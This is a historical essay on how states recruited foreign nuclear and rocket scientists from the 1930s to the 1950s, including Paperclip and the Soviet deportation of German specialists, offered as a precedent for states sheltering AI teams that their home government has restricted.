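# States Recruiting Foreign Weapons and Rocket Scientists as a Precedent for Sheltering AI Teams

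## What a state gains when it recruits another country's technologists

Since the 1930s, governments have built rockets and nuclear weapons partly with scientists and engineers from other countries. Some of these people were refugees, some signed contracts, and some left home under armed guard. This history matters to artificial intelligence because if a government halts or restricts an AI project, the staff may go abroad. It is relevant to whether another state would take them in and what would follow if it did.

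The *home state* is the state the specialists belong to as citizens, residents or companies, and it could try to keep them or call them back. The *host state* takes them in and puts them to work. A *third state* is any other state that acts because the move threatens it. *Sheltering* means letting a team continue work that its home state has forbidden or restricted, so a host that hires foreign engineers on the open market is not sheltering them. *Denial* means recruiting a specialist mainly so that a rival cannot. In a pure case, the host would not much mind if the specialist never did any useful work. An *exit control* is a legal or practical barrier to leaving a country.

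### Why a state wants the people as well as the papers

Recruiting another country's technologists is usually said to give a state their *tacit knowledge*, which it cannot fully get from published papers or stolen blueprints. This is skill learned by doing, such as riding a bicycle, and it moves with the people who have it. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain. The early history of the cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles, is an example. Its inventor, Ernest Lawrence, and his group at Berkeley published many papers about it, but Dennis recounts in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that other laboratories often failed to build one without a former student of Lawrence's. When Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the 1930s, wanted a cyclotron in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure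 the project succeeded.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons in a 1995 article, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996). They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By then the American designers had computer programs of up to a million lines and the fastest machines in the world, but they said the programs still left out major pieces of physics. The designers considered a prediction pretty good if the measured yield of a test explosion came within 25 percent of it. They filled the gap with what they called judgment, a feel for which parts of a program to trust and which small changes to a weapon matter. A new designer with a background in the right physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully competent. The United States had around fifty good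 designers in the late 1980s. One of them had tried to put the knowledge into a classified textbook and failed.

Manufacturing depended on the same kind of skill. When a component was nicked or scratched, the factory sent a report to the laboratory, where a designer decided whether the flaw mattered. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each weapon system.

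These witnesses had a stake in the answer, because many weapons designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and the more their work depended on judgment, the stronger the case for letting them keep testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but reply that the minority of laboratory staff who favored a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge either. MacKenzie and Spinardi also found evidence in the history of the bomb that did not depend on testimony.

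Physicists had the basic idea of the atomic bomb by April 1943, when Robert Serber lectured on it to the first recruits at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. The first plan for the laboratory called for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Most of the added staff worked on problems the physicists had considered minor, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles, or finding a crucible that could hold molten plutonium.

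Every later program started with the knowledge that a bomb was possible, and two of them started with a detailed description of one. None of the four below was faster than the original, by the dates that MacKenzie gives:

| Program | Work began | First test | Years | Contact with designers of an earlier bomb | Tried to copy an earlier design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | none existed | no |
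| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | no | yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | yes | yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | no | no evidence of it |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | no | no |

The Soviet team worked from a diagram and description that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed to Soviet intelligence. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people and had to explain why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. By his account, Soviet scientists and engineers "had to do all the same calculations and experiments" as the Americans.

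Tacit knowledge moves with people, but each person carries only a share of it, as Britain's atomic bomb project shows. More than twenty members of the British team had worked at Los Alamos, but they were less than one percent of its 3,000 staff, and each had seen only part of the work. They could list the bomb's components and explain its principle, but none of them knew how to make the crucibles, and they had left their written records in America. The British project took five years and more than a thousand weapons staff, who ended up using PVC tape to fill gaps between the explosive charges.

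The years in the table probably overstate the delay caused by missing skill. Each of these countries also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that nobody knows how long the design work would have taken if the material had already been available.

The main objection comes from R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer who once advised the US State Department. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he concludes from the history of some twenty countries that nearly all states could, without foreign help, build a basic 1960s gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that separates out the kind of uranium a bomb needs. Fourteen countries succeeded with minimal technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). If Kemp is right, foreign recruits become less valuable each year as machine tools improve and anyone can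 buy equipment that does what only a few people once could. Dennis describes the same change in biology, where a machine from a catalog now copies DNA, a job that once took a technician with "golden hands."

This is a good objection to the idea that tacit knowledge protects a technology forever. It is a weaker objection to the idea that recruits are valuable early on, while a technique is still new and nobody sells the equipment. Kemp also says in MIT News' *3 Questions* that one human obstacle remains, because a state must still know how to run a research and development program, and Libya, and possibly Iraq, did not. Dennis estimates that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a weapons program but will make it slower, costlier and more prone to early failure. On that view, a recruit mostly saves the host time.

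Successful nuclear states usually gained that time by sending their own people abroad to train and then bringing them home. South Africa, for instance, had five of its laboratory heads train at Argonne, an American national laboratory. Carrigan (2007) found in *Learning to build the bomb* that these states almost never recruited foreigners for any significant part of their programs. The large exception is the first nuclear program, which employed many foreigners, largely because Germany and its allies had driven them out.

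### The physicists Germany expelled, 1933–1945

On April 7, 1933, the new Nazi government issued a civil service law that let it dismiss officials who were not of "Aryan" descent or whom it considered politically undesirable. German professors were civil servants, so the law applied to them immediately. Ash, in *Forced Migration and Scientific Change after 1933*, estimates that a few thousand academics and research scientists were among the more than half a million refugees who left Germany. A ministry list from autumn 1934 already included 614 university teachers.

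Of the 325 physicists with the right to teach at a German university, 50 (15 percent) emigrated. The losses were very uneven. All 50 came from fifteen institutions, which tended to be larger and more inventive, and the famous institutes of physics and mathematics at Göttingen lost nearly everybody.

Germany expelled the talent in this case and made no general effort to keep it. The limits on movement were in the receiving countries. The Depression had left American and British academics afraid for their own jobs, and the committees that helped refugees also selected for the people who would most improve a department. One prominent academic reportedly said, "Hitler shakes the tree, and I gather the apples." Turkey went further and recruited émigrés to build up institutions that it lacked. Denying Germany these scientists was not a visible motive, since in 1933 nobody had a military reason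 to keep a nuclear physicist away from it. This was not quite sheltering either, because Germany had banned the people from their posts but had nothing against the physics.

The discovery of nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938 gave states a military reason to recruit foreign physicists. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Britain, wrote a memorandum arguing that an atomic bomb was feasible, which led to a British research program under the MAUD Committee. Vannevar Bush, who ran American defense research, learned of the British work, and President Roosevelt gave a first approval to an American atomic program in October 1941. Peierls later went to Los Alamos with the British mission, as did Klaus Fuchs, another refugee from Germany. Hans Bethe, who had lost his post at Tübingen in 1933, ran the laboratory's theoretical division. Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner, Hungarians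 who had worked in Germany, also joined the American project, as did Enrico Fermi, who had left Fascist Italy in 1938. Fermi's group in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942.

These people brought long experience of nuclear physics and a conviction that a bomb could be built. They had no tacit knowledge of how to build one, because nobody did. As MacKenzie notes, physicists in France, Germany and the Soviet Union do not seem to have shared this confidence widely, and neither the German nor the Soviet government believed before 1945 that a bomb justified spending on the American scale. The confidence was partly misplaced. Wigner advised Teller not to bother with Los Alamos because he thought designing the weapon would be easy once there was enough plutonium. He badly underestimated the work, but that kind of mistake can help a project get started.

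The hosts then had to build an industry. At Hanford, in Washington State, 45,000 workers built the reactors that made plutonium. The gaseous-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, enriched uranium. According to a passage from Kemp in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), it employed about 12,000 people at its wartime peak, covered 44 acres under one roof, and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. The plutonium alone cost about a billion dollars at 1940s prices. The United States had what Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, calls absorption capacity, meaning the money, organizational maturity and freedom to experiment that a country needs before it can use what comes in from outside.

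Britain had Frisch and Peierls, and their memorandum, before the United States did, but it had no industry to spare in the middle of a war. From 1943 it was the junior partner in an American project. The United States tested a bomb in 1945, and Britain did not test its own until 1952.

It is hard to say how much Germany lost. It found successors for many of the people it had dismissed, and around the time Roosevelt approved the American bomb project in 1941, it decided against a full-scale project of its own. Ash warns against assuming that Germany would have had exactly the same achievements if the émigrés had stayed. New colleagues and better-funded laboratories abroad changed what they worked on. The bomb is an extreme example, since it needed both the refugees and Oak Ridge.

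The Soviet Union, the third state, responded with espionage. According to Mackenzie and Spinardi in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, its intelligence service knew of the Western research by September 1941. Fuchs, who was both one of the host countries' most valuable recruits and one of their worst leaks, handed over his description of the bomb in June 1945. Britain's postwar bomb team then relied on his outstanding memory of the work at Los Alamos.

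### AI teams, model weights and compute

An *AI team* is a group of researchers and engineers able to build or improve the most capable AI models. Its members carry skill in their heads, as the physicists did, but they might also be able to carry the finished product. *Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it. The Soviet Union took four years to test a bomb after receiving Fuchs's description of one, whereas a state could use copied weights as soon as it had the computers ready. It would still need *compute*, the specialized chips and data centers used to train and run AI models, which is the closest equivalent in AI to Hanford and Oak Ridge. The need for compute is one reason some people argue that AI companies could not leave the United States even if they wanted to.

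### Four questions for each episode

The later episodes differ in almost every detail, but the same four questions apply to all of them:

1. **Who could stop the move?** The home state is the obvious candidate. A host can also refuse entry, as the refugees of the 1930s often found, and a third state can put pressure on the host or on the specialists themselves.
2. **What did the host supply?** Salaries are the cheap part. Factories, test sites, materials and trained local staff cost far more, and a host may not have them.
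3. **What did the host gain, and how soon?** The fair comparison is with what the host would have managed without the recruits, which usually takes some guesswork.
4. **How did other states respond?** A home state may do nothing, demand its people back or offer them something better. A third state has fewer legal means, and some have turned to spying or violence.

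## The United States recruits German rocket engineers, 1945–1959

The German government drove many of its physicists abroad in 1933. By the summer of 1945 that government had collapsed, and the armies occupying Germany were competing for its engineers. They most wanted the people who had built the V-2, a supersonic rocket that Germany had fired at London and Antwerp. Wernher von Braun, who had led the design team, surrendered to American soldiers in Austria on May 2, 1945, with several colleagues.

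The Americans were looking for equipment and papers as well as people. Boghardt's *Covert Legions* (2022), a US Army history, recounts that special British and American units followed the combat troops into factories and laboratories, and that they and other teams shipped 700,000 pounds of equipment to the United States. One interrogator recalled learning more from a few days of conversation with key Germans than from "all the running around and digging for drawings." The army listed the people it wanted to find with the help of Werner Osenberg, a captured official of the German Research Council, who told the Americans about nearly every important German scientist.

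### From Overcast to Paperclip

On July 20, 1945, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the American armed services, combined these efforts in Project Overcast, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Paperclip*. Overcast allowed the army to bring as many as 350 German scientists and engineers to the United States for a short time. Its stated purpose was to help win the war against Japan, although General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, noted that postwar research would benefit too.

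Japan surrendered within weeks, which removed Overcast's stated purpose. The contracts promised no career, and families had to wait in a housing project in Bavaria, where their gossip soon exposed the secret program. Many candidates hesitated to sign. The army's recruiters thought 350 places were far too few, and Major Robert Staver, who was hiring rocket engineers, wanted that many for his own organization. Overcast ultimately recruited fewer than 200 people.

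The Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency ran the program from Washington. According to the National Archives' *Records of the Secretary of Defense (RG 330)*, it was a subcommittee of the Joint Chiefs' intelligence committee, with members from the army, the navy, the air staff and the State Department. Its officers compiled a dossier on each candidate and administered the rules on whom to accept.

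In March 1946 the program became Paperclip, a name that Boghardt traces to the paperclips that officers put on the folders of people they wanted. Paperclip offered up to 1,000 places, long-term contracts and permission to bring families. These terms seem to have come some months after the name, although Boghardt dates them to March as well. General Joseph McNarney, the American commander in Europe, sent Washington a message about the scientists on July 17, 1946. The reply, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *SWNCC 257 File*, listed the 1,000 places, the longer stays and the families as changes still under consideration. It also mentioned a new purpose, "to provide also for denial."

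### Contracts, custody and citizenship

The army flew von Braun and the first of his colleagues to Delaware in September 1945. None of them had gone through the normal visa process or the standard denazification procedures, which the Allies used to remove Nazis from public life. The rocket team then lived and worked at Fort Bliss, an army post in Texas. They had contracts and salaries, but they were in military custody and needed an escort to leave the post.

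Hagmann (2023), in *Physicists as reparations?*, follows Hans Ziegler, an electrical engineer who joined the army's Signal Corps laboratories in New Jersey in 1947. He had no valid visa, and a denazification court in Germany was still considering his case, which it eventually dropped because he was gone. An officer reported regularly on his work and his behavior outside it, and investigators read his mail. In May 1949 the Signal Corps sent him to Niagara Falls with an escort so that he could cross into Canada and come back with regular papers. He became a permanent resident in 1952 and a citizen in 1954. Members of the Fort Bliss team made a similar trip across the Mexican border, and von Braun became a citizen in 1955.

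The United States controlled whether recruits could leave as well as whether they could enter. Custody let the Americans watch a recruit for years before deciding whether to keep him, and made it hard for him to take a better offer elsewhere. Few recruits seem to have wanted such an offer at first. "We despised the French, we were afraid of the Russians," one of the Germans recalled, and he and his colleagues doubted that the British could afford them. Some did go home after a few years, including Georg Joos, a physicist who had headed research at the optics company Carl Zeiss.

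### What officials knew about Nazi records

The rules for Paperclip excluded anyone with a "Nazi or militaristic" record. Agents of the Counter Intelligence Corps, the army's security service, did much of the screening in Germany, and their reports raised serious concerns about the rocket team. The first agent to interview von Braun found him deceptive and opportunistic and advised against bringing him to the United States. Another report called Arthur Rudolph, a V-2 engineer, "100% Nazi, dangerous type" and suggested interning him. A third concerned Georg Rickhey, an official at Nordhausen, the underground factory where enslaved foreign laborers built V-2s. Rickhey had reportedly instigated the hanging of twelve of the laborers.

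All three men went to the United States. Military government officials in Germany had classified Rudolph as "an ardent Nazi," and the Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency inserted the word "not" before "an."

Navy Captain Bosquet Wev, who directed the agency running the program, acknowledged in April 1948 that most German scientists had belonged to the Nazi Party or one of its affiliates, but argued that, with very few exceptions, they had joined under pressure of circumstances. A month earlier he had told the State Department that taking Nazi affiliations seriously was "beating a dead Nazi horse" when communism was the far greater threat. Both statements appear in *Post-World War II Recruitment of German Scientists* (1995), a staff memorandum for the US government's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments. The army's director of intelligence in Washington also pressed the State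 Department to grant visas to controversial recruits.

The screening did keep some people out. Karl Krejci-Graf, an Austrian expert on shale oil, had been a captain in the SS, and the army barred him from leaving the small Bavarian town where it had found him. He may have had a worse record than the rocket engineers, but he also had less to offer the army.

When the War Department told the public about Paperclip in November 1946, Albert Einstein and about forty other prominent people protested to President Truman. Secretary of War Robert Patterson replied to a similar complaint from a group of scientists that the Russians had taken many Germans too. But public pressure forced the army to send Rickhey back to Germany, where a US military court tried him for war crimes in 1947 and acquitted him for lack of evidence. Rudolph stayed for decades, and gave up his citizenship and left only after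 the Justice Department confronted him with evidence about his use of slave labor at Nordhausen. The National Archives dates his departure to 1984, while Boghardt gives 1982.

### Exploitation and denial

American officials had two reasons for hiring Germans. The first, which they called exploitation, was to use German knowledge in American research. The second, denial, became more important as relations with the Soviet Union worsened.

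The United States began keeping German specialists from the Soviets before it had a policy of doing so. At the end of the war, American and British troops held Thuringia and Saxony, which were due to become part of the Soviet zone. Before they withdrew in the summer of 1945, the British moved 250 specialists west and the Americans moved about ten times as many. Many were glad to go, but the army removed others by force. Under Overcast, which began at about the same time, the Americans still chose people purely on merit.

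Keeping German expertise from Moscow became a formal aim of the program in 1946. On July 12, before McNarney's message and the Joint Chiefs' reply, the Joint Chiefs' intelligence committee listed the fields to withhold, which included nuclear physics, guided missiles, and chemical and biological warfare. A British government paper reproduced by History Commons recorded an unofficial report that the Americans had just decided to remove about 1,000 German experts and their families "expressly to deny them to a potentially hostile power." According to a memorandum to Wev in the CIA's *Intelligence Value of German Scientists in the Atomic Energy Field*, the emphasis in the atomic field had been on denying German talents to potential enemies and using them for the United States or its friends.

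By 1949 American military officials thought the first aim, exploiting German wartime science, had been achieved "fairly thorough[ly]," according to a document in the CIA's files. That year the agency responsible for Paperclip nevertheless suggested using "physical restraint" to stop key scientists from leaving the American and British zones. A top-secret American list from 1949 named Austrian scientists, including the physicists Lise Meitner, Erwin Schrödinger and Wolfgang Pauli, whose return to Austria "should be forestalled at all costs." In August 1951 B. R. Shute, an American intelligence official in Frankfurt, wrote that he knew of no function the agency had in scientific matters beyond the denial program. His letter is in the CIA's *Reply to Memoranda HITE* (1951).

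The later recruits also look like the product of a policy of denial. The head of the US Air Force's School of Aviation Medicine wrote in 1951 that his first group of Paperclip scientists had included several of real value, but that the second, which arrived in 1949, was generally less competent. Editha Karl-Kroupa, a chemist who specialized in radioactive elements, arrived in New York in June 1953 without a job. Most government laboratories were not interested in her or expected delays over her security clearance. The agency wrote to more than twenty companies on her behalf, and she started work at Monsanto, a chemical company, seven months after arriving. A program meant only to fill vacancies would probably not have brought her over.

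General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the American atomic bomb project, opposed exploitation in atomic weapons and took a position close to pure denial. In November 1946 he wrote that he had no objection if carefully screened foreign physicists came and became citizens, but that they should have no contact with the atomic program "in any way." He feared that otherwise the security of its information would get out of control.

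In the May 1950 memorandum *German Scientists*, a CIA official called the early American effort to deny German scientists to the Soviet Union "almost a complete failure." He named thirteen who were in the Soviet Union, most of them probably working on atomic energy. The Americans had tried job offers, extra rations and reopened laboratories, but they had no firm policy, and immigration rules got in the way. Josef Schintlmeister, one of the thirteen, came to the American zone in 1946 to recruit for the Soviets, but nobody could make him a firm offer of a job in the United States. American officials considered kidnapping him and planned to compromise him with his employers, but he went back to Russia. The official concluded that closing a border would not hold people who wanted to leave unless they had a better offer.

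His evidence came mainly from atomic science, where Groves had barred foreigners from the most attractive jobs. The Americans did better with rockets, because they had von Braun and much of his senior staff. But the Soviet Union had hired other V-2 specialists in its occupation zone, and deported them to Soviet territory in October 1946.

### How many came

Many accounts say that Paperclip brought 1,600 specialists to the United States. A History.com article by Schumm, for example, gives roughly 1,600 scientists along with their families. The staff of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments wrote of "at least 1,600 scientists and their dependents," which could mean the same thing or could mean 1,600 people in all. They were also counting later programs that ran into the early 1970s. Other counts are much lower:

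| Number | What it counts | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 200 | Recruits under Overcast | Boghardt |
| 475 | Paperclip scientists who had arrived by early 1948 | Boghardt |
| 642 | Foreign specialists who arrived from May 1945 to December 1952, not all of them German or Austrian | Hagmann |
| About 900 | Specialists from Germany and Austria | Michael Neufeld, as cited by Hagmann |
| About 1,700 | Case files in the National Archives | Hagmann |

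Much of the confusion may come from the case files. The National Archives describes them as dossiers on more than 1,500 people who came to the United States, but Hagmann points out that some of those people came by other routes and others never left Europe. Of 225 files from the start of the alphabet, only 128 belonged to people who had immigrated under these programs. At that rate, 1,700 files would represent about 970 arrivals, which is close to the estimate by Neufeld, a historian of the German rocket program. Some files from the late 1950s may be missing, so the true number could be somewhat higher. Still, 1,600 is probably too high for specialists alone and is more plausible as a count that includes their families.

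### From the V-2 to the Redstone

As planned, the army brought home the parts of a hundred V-2s from Nordhausen. In the spring of 1946 American crews began firing rebuilt V-2s at White Sands, a test range in New Mexico, with von Braun's team as advisers. General Electric did much of the assembly and testing under an army contract. Americans learned to handle a large rocket from these launches, so the first benefit came within a year.

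Developing a new missile took much longer. The postwar army had little money for one, and von Braun's team spent several years at Fort Bliss without a major weapon to build. The army moved them to Redstone Arsenal in Huntsville, Alabama, in 1950, the year the Korean War began and military budgets rose. Their Redstone missile, which could carry a nuclear warhead about 200 miles, first flew in August 1953, almost eight years after von Braun reached Delaware. American companies supplied much of the missile. North American Aviation, an aircraft company, built the engine after studying the V-2's and improving on it, and Chrysler manufactured the missile.

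The team had worked together to take a large rocket from the first drawings through hundreds of test failures to mass production, which no American group had done by 1945. In 1958 their Jupiter-C, a modified Redstone, launched the first Western satellite. In late 1959 President Eisenhower decided to transfer the team to NASA, the new civilian space agency, where they developed the booster that sent astronauts to the moon.

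It is harder to say what the United States would have achieved without the German engineers. The aircraft company Convair, not von Braun's team, developed the air force's Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile, although the engines descended from North American's work on the V-2. This suggests that the country would have had long-range missiles anyway, probably somewhat later. One army intelligence officer credited the recruits with "all our satellites, jet aircraft, rockets, almost everything else," but the army's own historian considers this an exaggeration.

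Other recruits did important work in fields that get less attention. Ziegler worked on solar cells for satellites and later directed a research laboratory with 400 staff. Kurt Lehovec, a Czech physicist, came to the Signal Corps in 1947 and later moved to industry. There, his 1959 patent on electrically separating the parts of a chip helped make integrated circuits possible. Hagmann notes that these recruits came at a good time for military laboratories, because many American physicists had left government work for universities and companies after the war.

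### Why the people mattered more than the pages

The Americans also tried to obtain German technology from documents, without recruiting Germans. They screened about 3 billion pages from factories and research institutes, selected tens of millions to turn into reports, and sold the reports to companies in the United States and abroad. O'Reagan (2014), in *Science, Technology, and Know-How*, compares this effort with the British and French ones. He finds that officials in each country disagreed about whether microfilm could transfer a technology or people had to learn it through hands-on work, and that their assumptions shaped what they did in Germany.

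The Allies had full control of Germany and could copy almost anything they liked, but they repeatedly found that reports were not enough. O'Reagan attributes this to tacit knowledge and quotes the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who said in 1948 that "the best way to send information is to wrap it up in a person." To use a German technology, a company usually had to work closely with Germans for a sustained period.

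The rocket program fits this explanation but does not prove it, because the army had the people, the papers and parts for a hundred rockets at the same time. The papers had some value too, and one expert at the time thought the captured material as a whole would save American industry billions of dollars. O'Reagan's broader evidence is more persuasive, because it covers many ordinary industries in which companies had the reports and still needed the Germans. Contact with these companies also helped West Germany, which was again an economic and scientific power within about ten years.

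### Britain, France and the wider emigration

Britain recruited more than 800 German scientists, technicians and engineers, as Hall shows in *A Completely Open Race* (2019). It paid them about 400 marks a month on average, while Soviet offers ran from 800 to 8,000. In December 1946 a British cabinet committee adopted a policy of denying scientists to the Soviet Union, and officials opened "transit hotels" in the British zone where scientists could wait for a job. By April 1948 the scheme had handled 321 specialists, but one British official complained that some had become permanent residents. British agents in the field thought the policy might have delayed Soviet projects but had hardly prevented them. France was less scrupulous. French officials seized Otto Ambros, a chemical weapons expert, while he was on his way to detention before a war crimes trial, and put him to work for a time.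 French recruiters also went into the American zone to hire scientists. When the Americans complained, the French general responsible replied that he did not have enough information to settle the matter.

Hagmann reports Neufeld's figure of 6,000 to 7,000 emigrating specialists. Hagmann's wording could mean that all of them went to the United States, but the figure makes more sense as a total for every host country. If so, the United States took about one in seven. About two thirds of its recruits were aerospace specialists, and it got most of the leading rocket designers. Other Germans went on to Argentina, India, Spain and Egypt, often to help start an aircraft industry. The recruits' value depended heavily on what the host already had. Britain and the United States, for instance, needed little help with jet engines because their own designs were already advanced.

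### No German government could object

For most legal purposes, Germany was not a home state in 1945. The four occupying powers had taken over its government, so nobody could refuse von Braun a passport, ask for his return or offer him a competing job on Germany's behalf. The occupiers had also banned military research in Germany, so the governments that hired the rocket engineers had also put them out of work, which is almost the opposite of sheltering them.

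Some Germans objected. Werner Kliefoth, a nuclear physicist, was mayor of Heidenheim, where the Americans had moved 400 scientists and their families from the Soviet zone. He argued in a 1947 article that Germany could rebuild a dismantled factory but could not replace lost talent. He could do nothing more than publish his objection, and only protests from other occupying powers carried any weight. Stalin, for example, complained at the Potsdam Conference in July 1945 about the removals from the future Soviet zone.

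A state that takes in an AI team today would face a home government with laws, courts and embassies, so recruitment after West Germany gained its own government in 1949 is a better guide than recruitment in 1945. In the summer of 1951, American recruiters were still offering jobs to German scientists under Project 63, the successor to Paperclip. Shute wrote that the German government and the British had been about to protest officially. He blamed officials in Washington for not understanding the program's effect on Germany "in 1951, not in 1946." American officials in Germany prevented the protests partly by having the recruiters sent back to Washington.

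The head of the CIA's scientific intelligence office feared the program could become an international incident, according to the CIA's *Conversation with Mr. Park Armstrong, Department of State* (1951). By early September he believed the army had ordered a halt to recruiting, at least temporarily. West Germany was still under occupation and had not yet lodged a formal protest.

The pause had ended by November 1952, when Ziegler returned to Europe with an army delegation that hoped to hire sixty young experts in cities including Heidelberg, Berlin and Vienna. The main attraction was a salary well above West German levels. Recruitment declined during the 1950s as German employers began to offer scientists better jobs at home.

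## The Soviet Union deports German specialists and sends them home, 1945–1958

The Soviet Union started with less than the United States. When its troops reached Peenemünde, the V-2 development center on the Baltic coast, in early May 1945, the leading engineers had left long before. Most of the equipment and papers were also gone, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Soviet rocket research in Germany after World War II*.

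Boris Chertok, a Soviet aerospace engineer, tried to win some of them back. Smithsonian magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists* recounts that his agents secretly entered the American zone and offered high salaries, food rations and a job inside Germany, which the Americans would not promise. Few accepted. The most important recruit was Helmut Gröttrup, an expert on the V-2's flight controls, who seems to have wanted to stay in Germany rather than become a minor member of von Braun's team. The Soviets gave him a large house and about $1,250 a month, and put him in charge of hundreds of Germans at a new institute in Bleicherode, near the underground V-2 factory.

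The institute's job was to reconstruct the V-2 program, first in documents and then by building missiles. The NSA's declassified *Early History of the Soviet Missile Program (1945-1953)* lists detailed studies of ballistics, manufacturing procedures, acceptance tests and the missile's use by troops. In 1946 the Germans and their Soviet colleagues restarted a production line that built about a dozen missiles. The historian Christoph Mick, who worked in the Soviet archives, thinks that Gröttrup then had better working conditions than the Germans in America and more say over his work than von Braun. In *Serving Two Dictators*, he attributes this to the Soviet leadership's early decision to put large resources into rockets.

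But a missile program in occupied Germany was hard to hide. In May 1946 a Soviet artillery official complained that too many Germans had direct access to plans for the next generation of rockets. The program was also rebuilding Germany's arms industry, which broke Allied agreements and could have led the other occupying powers to demand inspections. On May 13 Stalin signed a secret decision to move all the missile work to the Soviet Union by the end of the year.

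### The night of October 22, 1946

Ivan Serov, who headed the Soviet secret police in Germany, planned the deportation as a surprise, to "prevent Germans from running away." He called it Operation Osoaviakhim, after a Soviet volunteer organization for aviation enthusiasts. Before dawn on October 22, some 2,500 security officers, with soldiers and interpreters, woke specialists across the Soviet zone and told them to pack. The soldiers loaded their furniture. Wives could stay behind if their husbands did not insist on taking them, and a few stayed. Ninety-two trains then carried the specialists and their families east.

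When Gröttrup asked when he could go home, Dmitry Ustinov, the minister of armaments, joked that he could go once he could fly around the world in a rocket. Gröttrup dictated a protest on the train, and Soviet officials returned it to him in December, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow*. They told him that the Soviet Union had a legal right to deport Germans to help rebuild the country, and warned that he could end up in the Urals if he did not cooperate. As in the American case, there was no German government that could object.

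The published numbers differ mostly because some count only specialists and others include their families:

| Number | What it counts | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,200 | Specialists on Serov's list for October 1946 | RussianSpaceWeb |
| About 2,300 | Specialists taken that night | Mick |
| About 3,000 | Specialists taken from 1945 to 1947 | Mick |
| 6,000–7,000 | People Serov expected to move in October 1946, with families | RussianSpaceWeb |
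| 177 | Rocket specialists, from Russian records | RussianSpaceWeb |
| 495 | Germans in the care of the main rocket institute, with families | RussianSpaceWeb |
| 350–400 | Missile specialists in the Soviet Union by 1948 | NSA |

The Soviet total of about 3,000 specialists is roughly three times the lower estimates for Paperclip. More than half of the people on Serov's list worked on aircraft, but it also included 500 rocket specialists, so either the police found far fewer than they wanted or many went to other ministries. Gröttrup called the distribution a "cattle market," and as many as 30 of his former staff went to work for others.

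This may also explain why the American estimate of missile specialists is twice the Russian figure. The NSA estimated that there were 350 to 400 specialists, with about half of them, or 175 to 200, on the island of Gorodomlya. Russian records show 170 there at the start of 1949. The two sources therefore nearly agree on the size of Gröttrup's group, and the rest of the American total may be guidance and radio experts whom the Russians counted elsewhere.

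### Gröttrup's group on Gorodomlya

Before they deported the Germans, the Soviets had planned to isolate them. A secret order of August 31, 1946, created Branch 1 of NII-88, the new rocket institute at Podlipki, outside Moscow. According to Zak's *History of the Gorodomlya Island*, the branch was meant to employ German engineers while keeping them away from the institute's main work. The branch was on Gorodomlya, an island in a lake about 200 miles northwest of Moscow. Seventy-three specialists went straight there, while Gröttrup and others first worked at Podlipki.

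Gröttrup earned 8,500 rubles a month, while Sergei Korolev, the chief Soviet designer, earned 6,000 and the average Russian engineer about 1,000. He also had a six-room villa and a chauffeur. But the Soviet Union had little of the industry his work required. NII-88 occupied a half-abandoned artillery plant where the design offices lacked even tables, and rocket parts from Germany lay in the snow beside the railway, turning into scrap.

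The Germans helped write Russian documentation for the V-2, set up production and prepare the first flights. In the fall of 1947 a Soviet-German team launched eleven V-2s from Kapustin Yar, a new test range on the steppe. *The Forgotten Rocketeers* (Kokonos and Johnson, 2019) notes that at least one strayed 180 kilometers off course. The next year the Soviets built the R-1, a copy of the V-2 made entirely from Soviet parts, but did not perfect it until 1950. By then it was nearly obsolete as a weapon, though building it had trained a generation of engineers.

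After the V-2 flights the authorities moved almost all the remaining rocket specialists to Gorodomlya. Barbed wire ringed the island, guards watched both piers, and the wives needed an escort to go shopping on the mainland. The group had its own wind tunnel, electronics laboratory and engine test stand. But it could not hire outside suppliers and had little idea what Korolev was doing.

Gröttrup's first big project there was the G-1, an improved V-2 with a longer range, which he had begun at Podlipki. Its warhead would separate from the rocket before re-entry, and its fuel tanks would double as the outer wall to save weight. Soviet reviewers praised it in September 1947 and December 1948. According to Astronautix's *G-1*, they found it better in many respects than Korolev's R-2. But Korolev's deputy argued that Soviet factories could build the R-2 more easily, and the R-2 went into development.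 Gröttrup said further work on the G-1 was pointless unless his team could build and test it.

In April 1949 Ustinov came to the island and asked for a missile to carry three tons about 3,000 kilometers. He did not tell the Germans that Korolev's team was working to the same specification on a missile called the R-3. Gröttrup proposed the G-4, also called the R-14, a slim, single-stage cone 24 meters tall. Commissions from Moscow took away the drawings in July and August, and Ustinov returned in October, apparently with Korolev. More questions followed in 1950, but nobody invited Gröttrup to help build the missile. The group also sketched two-stage rockets and an unmanned bomber. Zak's *German Legacy in the Soviet Rocketry* reports that none of the group's designs got past the preliminary stage.

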